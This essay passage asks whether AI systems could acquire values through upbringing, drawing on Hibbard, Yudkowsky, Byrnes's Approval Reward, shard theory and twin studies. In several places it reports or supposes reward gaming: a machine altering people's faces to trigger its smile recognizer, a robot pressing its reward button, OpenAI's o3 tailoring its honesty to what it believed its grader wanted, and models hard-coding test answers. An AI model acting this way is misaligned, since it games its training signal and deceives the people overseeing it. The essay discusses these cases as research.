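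Hibbard was probably right that a very capable machine would know what people mean by a smile. Today's language models can explain that a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person. But a machine could know this and still make tiny faces if its recognizer rewarded them, just as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's learner moved in loops because its reward model mistakenly rewarded loops.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker as a forecast, though. Countless ways of classifying fit any set of examples, but that doesn't make the bizarre ones likely. People and trained networks usually recognize smiles on faces they have never seen. The argument also assumes that the machine will pursue whatever triggers its reward, which some researchers dispute.

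Even if a recognizer identified every human smile correctly, the machine could still cheat by fixing people's faces in a permanent smile. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) accepts that his 2001 proposal might lead a machine to alter people to express more happiness. He proposes judging the future by the values people have before the machine can change them. The machine would model each person as they are now, let the modelled person explore a simulated future, and ask them to score it between 0 and 1.

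Suppose a woman rates her ordinary life 0.8 and a life of surgically induced delight 0.1, but would rate the second life 1 after the surgery. A machine that acted on her later rating would operate. Using her present rating would prevent this, but it could also block changes she would later be glad of, such as coming to hold a conviction she can't yet imagine. Hibbard's general formula can use people's values from a later date, but by then the machine may have influenced those values.

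### The lever and the machinery

Hibbard wanted to build love for humans into the machine. Other people hoped that an AI could become kind by growing up with kind parents, and Yudkowsky's *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008) argues against them. The title comes from a story about a spaceship captain who finds a lever on an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. He pries the lever off and takes it home, expecting his own ship to do the same. The argument goes like this:

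1. Responding to a condition takes more machinery than responding regardless. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs everything required to grow fur, plus a way to sense cold and a connection between the two.
2. Absorbing a culture is a response of this kind. Sending a lizard to college will not educate it.
3. The built-in response isn't always to copy. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of crude pidgins develop a language with full grammar, while Soviet indoctrination failed to produce selfless workers.
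4. Kind treatment therefore helps to make children kind only because evolution gave them machinery that responds to it that way.
5. An AI won't have this machinery unless somebody designs it. A machine that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips will still want that after a loving childhood.

Yudkowsky thinks people overlook the machinery because every healthy child has it. Parents differ in how they treat their children, so treatment seems to explain everything.

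It is hard to dispute that kind treatment isn't enough by itself. Even the ordinary learner in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid responded to its caregiver only because the researchers had made her approval part of its reward. But this rules out only the plan to rely on upbringing alone. Upbringing can still influence an AI if its developers also build it to respond to kind treatment. Yudkowsky allows for this, though he thinks the main problem is designing the right response.

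He also makes a stronger claim, that programming a machine to be nice regardless is easier than programming it to become nice if its parents are kind, so anyone who can't do the first can't do the second. This follows if niceness is like fur, because an animal needs the complete instructions for growing fur whatever the weather. But if niceness is more like a language, the program that learns could be the simpler one. A program that learns whichever language it hears could be much shorter than one that already contains the vocabulary of every language, because it gets the words from its surroundings. Kindness is probably a mixture, since a child may need an inborn concern for other people but can learn from her parents what counts as rude.

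Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing the human response to moral instruction line by line. Language models have since acquired some such responses by training on enormous amounts of human writing, a method his essay doesn't consider. His third premise has held up well for language models, since Jose and Stastny's reassuring documents about cheating backfired once training rewarded cheating.

Yudkowsky thinks the human machinery that makes children care about their parents' approval also makes them test limits and resent low status, so he doesn't want engineers to reproduce all of it. A designer would have to know which parts make children care about approval.

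### Approval from people who aren't there

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to identify those parts. In 2025 he described an inborn drive he calls *Approval Reward*. It makes people feel good when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them or with what they are doing, and bad when that person seems displeased. Imagining the person's reaction has a similar but weaker effect.

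The learner's own brain therefore produces the reward, and a thought about the caregiver is enough to trigger it. Suppose sharing a toy reduces a girl's reward by 1. If imagining her father's approval adds 1.5, she still gains 0.5 by sharing when he is out. If it adds only 0.5, she loses 0.5 and will tend to stop sharing. The drive can thus take over from the caregiver, as the internal social reward model does, but only while the imagined approval outweighs the loss.

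Byrnes expects the drive for approval to make people at least slightly reluctant to break norms in secret, at least in the short term. Being sure that nobody will find out doesn't immediately remove the feeling. He compares it to sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which can make you anxious even though you know the spider can't get out. He also thinks people may still break norms when they are confident of getting away with it.

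In this account, pride is often the small reward a person gets from imagining how people she admires would see her. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when she puts on a pair, even if none of her friends are there. Byrnes suspects that a typical person imagines such reactions perhaps 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

Approval could also influence which desires a person regards as her own. Byrnes imagines a woman who likes reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers, she will think of walking as what she really wants and blame a silly book for keeping her indoors, whereas if they admire readers, she will blame her restlessness for taking her away from the book. He suggests that when people think about themselves from the outside, they are reminded of how others see them, so it feels good to picture themselves doing what others admire.

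People follow norms selectively because their drive for approval depends on whose opinion matters to them. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. This fits Grusec and Goodnow's view that children are more likely to accept a message from a parent they want to please or resemble.

But it also means that what she has learned can change with her audience. If her friends disapprove of her interests, she can find new friends. Byrnes thinks the same drive leads people to hide problems, dodge blame and tell others what they want to hear. He thinks it also leads the powerful to surround themselves with flatterers. By the strict definition, a girl who shares only because of Approval Reward hasn't acquired sharing as a value. Her reward function is still the one she was born with, and she has learned what the people she admires like.

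If imagined approval is rewarding, an AI with a copy of this drive could also spend all day imagining approval, because the reward would reinforce the imagining. People seem to do this a little. Byrnes says that when somebody important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it. Imagined approval is presumably too faint to take over most people's lives, but an engineered version would need a similar limit.

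### How punishment gets started

Byrnes also uses Approval Reward to explain why people enforce norms. If a girl's friends admire honesty, she can show that she is on their side by criticizing a liar. One reader objected that this works only if her friends already see criticizing liars as a sign of valuing honesty. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would have reason to expect approval for doing so, so the drive could sustain punishment but not start it. The reader added that sympathy for victims might lead people to punish harmful acts, but it wouldn't explain why they also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

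Byrnes replied with a two-step theory. In the first step, people get angry for reasons unrelated to approval. For example, Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth argues for sushi, which makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice starts to see Beth as an enemy and lashes out.

In the second step, people notice that someone who gets angry at another person usually dislikes what that person is doing. For example, Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. When Ella wears skinny jeans, Carol gets angry at her, expecting Doris to conclude that Carol loves baggy jeans too. Carol enjoys the thought of Doris's approval, so she starts to punish a harmless act.

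The reader found this plausible if there is an explanation of how someone comes to count as an enemy, which Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out in detail. Norms may also start more simply. The berry-planting agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study based their rules on whatever zapping happened to occur early. People who wanted approval might similarly base a norm on a few chance outbursts, if bystanders saw a pattern in them.

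Much of this is speculation about the brain. Byrnes attributes the drive to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that he thinks also produces compassion and spite. The circuit would depend on neurons that register whether another person is a friend or an enemy, and he says that, as far as he knows, scientists haven't yet identified them. The figure of 10,000 moments a day is a guess. It is far more certain that people like approval and care what absent friends would think than that a single inborn circuit is responsible. A child might instead learn to enjoy the thought of her father's approval because good things have so often followed his actual approval.

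As of 2025, Byrnes had not decided whether an AI should have a drive for human approval. Designers could easily leave out spite by making the AI treat everybody as a friend. But he thinks people judge what others feel partly by briefly feeling it themselves, so an AI that lacked a major human emotion might misread people who feel it.

### Reward as a force that shapes the learner

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner explain human values with a simpler mechanism. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, these events build up a *shard*, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations.

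Turner argues more generally that reward need not become what a learner wants. His argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. In the simplest of them, each update has the form

change in weights = α × reward × (direction that makes the last action more likely)

where α is the learning rate. Reward determines how far the weights move and whether the action becomes more or less likely. The network doesn't have to represent reward or think about it for this to work.

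Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are mostly about trash, such as recognizing it and reaching for it. Later the robot finds out about the button and could press it. But by then its decisions come from computations about trash, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying up. Turner sees no more reason for the robot to start pursuing reward than for a robot trained in a blue room to start pursuing blue walls. If he is right, Hibbard's machine might come to care about whatever it was doing when people smiled, rather than about triggering its recognizer.

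This could explain why a girl goes on sharing without any internal reward. Praise has already strengthened a thought like "she has no toy, so I'll give her mine", and the thought remains after the father leaves. In the simple formula, a reward of 0 doesn't change the weights. A negative reward does, so if giving up a toy is unpleasant for her, the thought will weaken unless her friend's pleasure makes up for it. Many versions also subtract the reward the learner expected, so the thought weakens the first time she expects praise and gets none.

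Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's ordinary learner, which used a policy-gradient method, quickly stopped pursuing green squares once its caregiver left. Shaping by past rewards isn't enough to preserve a behaviour when training continues and the behaviour reduces reward. Turner could reply that the grid learner was too simple to protect what it had learned. He thinks that people generally avoid such traps because, given their existing values, they don't want to become the person they would turn into, as when somebody who cares about her dogs stays away from an addictive drug. A learner that can't foresee how an experience will change it can't protect itself in this way.

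If the girl learned that her father now admired children who kept their toys, Byrnes would expect her to start keeping hers, because in his view she had been sharing for her father's imagined approval. Turner would expect her to go on sharing, at least for a while, because in Turner's view praise had built a direct concern for her friend. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenAI's o3 and found that the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed its grader wanted. Unlike Turner's robot, that model had come to pay attention to the grader itself.

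Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will come to pursue reward for its own sake. He argued then that a learner wouldn't be thinking about reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen such thoughts, but he has since acknowledged that language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. He considers most reward hacking different from pursuing reward for its own sake, because a model that hard-codes an answer to pass a test is exploiting a badly specified task without tampering with the reward signal.

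According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on an online forum, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner, arguing that many reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward. The virtual dogs that planned ahead support this objection, since they went in loops to collect praise. Turner limits his argument mainly to learners that don't plan this way, but people and many AI systems do.

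Shard theory also challenges Yudkowsky's estimate of how much innate machinery an upbringing needs. Each brain learns its own concepts, so Pope and Turner doubt that genes could contain instructions for finding the concept of "friend" or "death" inside it. They think evolution supplied a general way of learning and some fairly crude rewards, and that experience built the rest. One reader objected that political attitudes are partly heritable. Turner agreed that genes influence these attitudes but didn't think they had to specify them. Mathematical skill is heritable too, and genes could affect it by adjusting how a part of the brain learns.

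### What twins and adopted children show

Researchers estimate the influence of genes and of the family home by comparing twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. Let A be the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes and C the share that comes from growing up in the same home. In the simplest model, the two kinds of twins correlate like this:

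identical twins = A + C

fraternal twins = ½A + C

If identical twins correlate at 0.45 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.25, A is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40 and C is 0.05. The remaining 0.55 includes experiences the twins don't share, luck and measurement error.

Results for adult personality often look roughly like this example. Bouchard and colleagues reported in 1990 that identical twins raised apart were about as similar in personality as those raised together. Adopted children who share a home but no genes tend to be little more alike in personality as adults than strangers. In 2002 Rhee and Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour, which is closer to values than personality is, and estimated that the shared home explained about 16% of the variation.

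The home matters more for some things. D'Onofrio and colleagues concluded in 1999 that people get their religious affiliation mainly from their culture, while genes also influence their religious attitudes and practice. Sacerdote studied Korean children whom an agency had placed with American families more or less at random. Those placed in small families with highly educated parents were about 16 percentage points more likely to finish college than those in large families with less educated parents.

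Byrnes takes heritability research to mean that differences in inborn drives explain more about adult personality than differences in childhood do. He suggests that people try out many ways of behaving throughout life and keep those that suit them. A strict father might then get a naturally blunt daughter to be polite at home without making her a polite adult. This partly supports Yudkowsky, since it suggests that moderate changes in parenting only modestly affect what kind of adult a child becomes.

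However, these studies explain differences between people, not what they have in common. Suppose every father in a study praised his children for sharing, and none of the children would have shared otherwise. Praise would explain why they all shared, but C would be zero because the homes didn't differ in this respect. Twin studies also miss some of what parents do. If a mother treats her twins differently, or the same treatment affects them differently, researchers count the effect as experience the twins don't share.

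The families in these studies mostly belong to the same society, and nearly all provide food, affection and conversation. Adoption agencies also screen out the worst homes. The studies therefore can't show what would happen to a child with no upbringing, or to an AI whose starting drives differed from a human's far more than children's drives differ from each other's.

In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers studied 136 young children in Romanian institutions, where a few staff looked after many children and each child received very little care. They randomly assigned half of the children to foster families. At three and a half years old, about half of the foster group had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to stay in institutions. Children who moved before the age of two were more likely to form a secure attachment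 than those who moved later, so the ability to respond to a caregiver may itself depend on early care.
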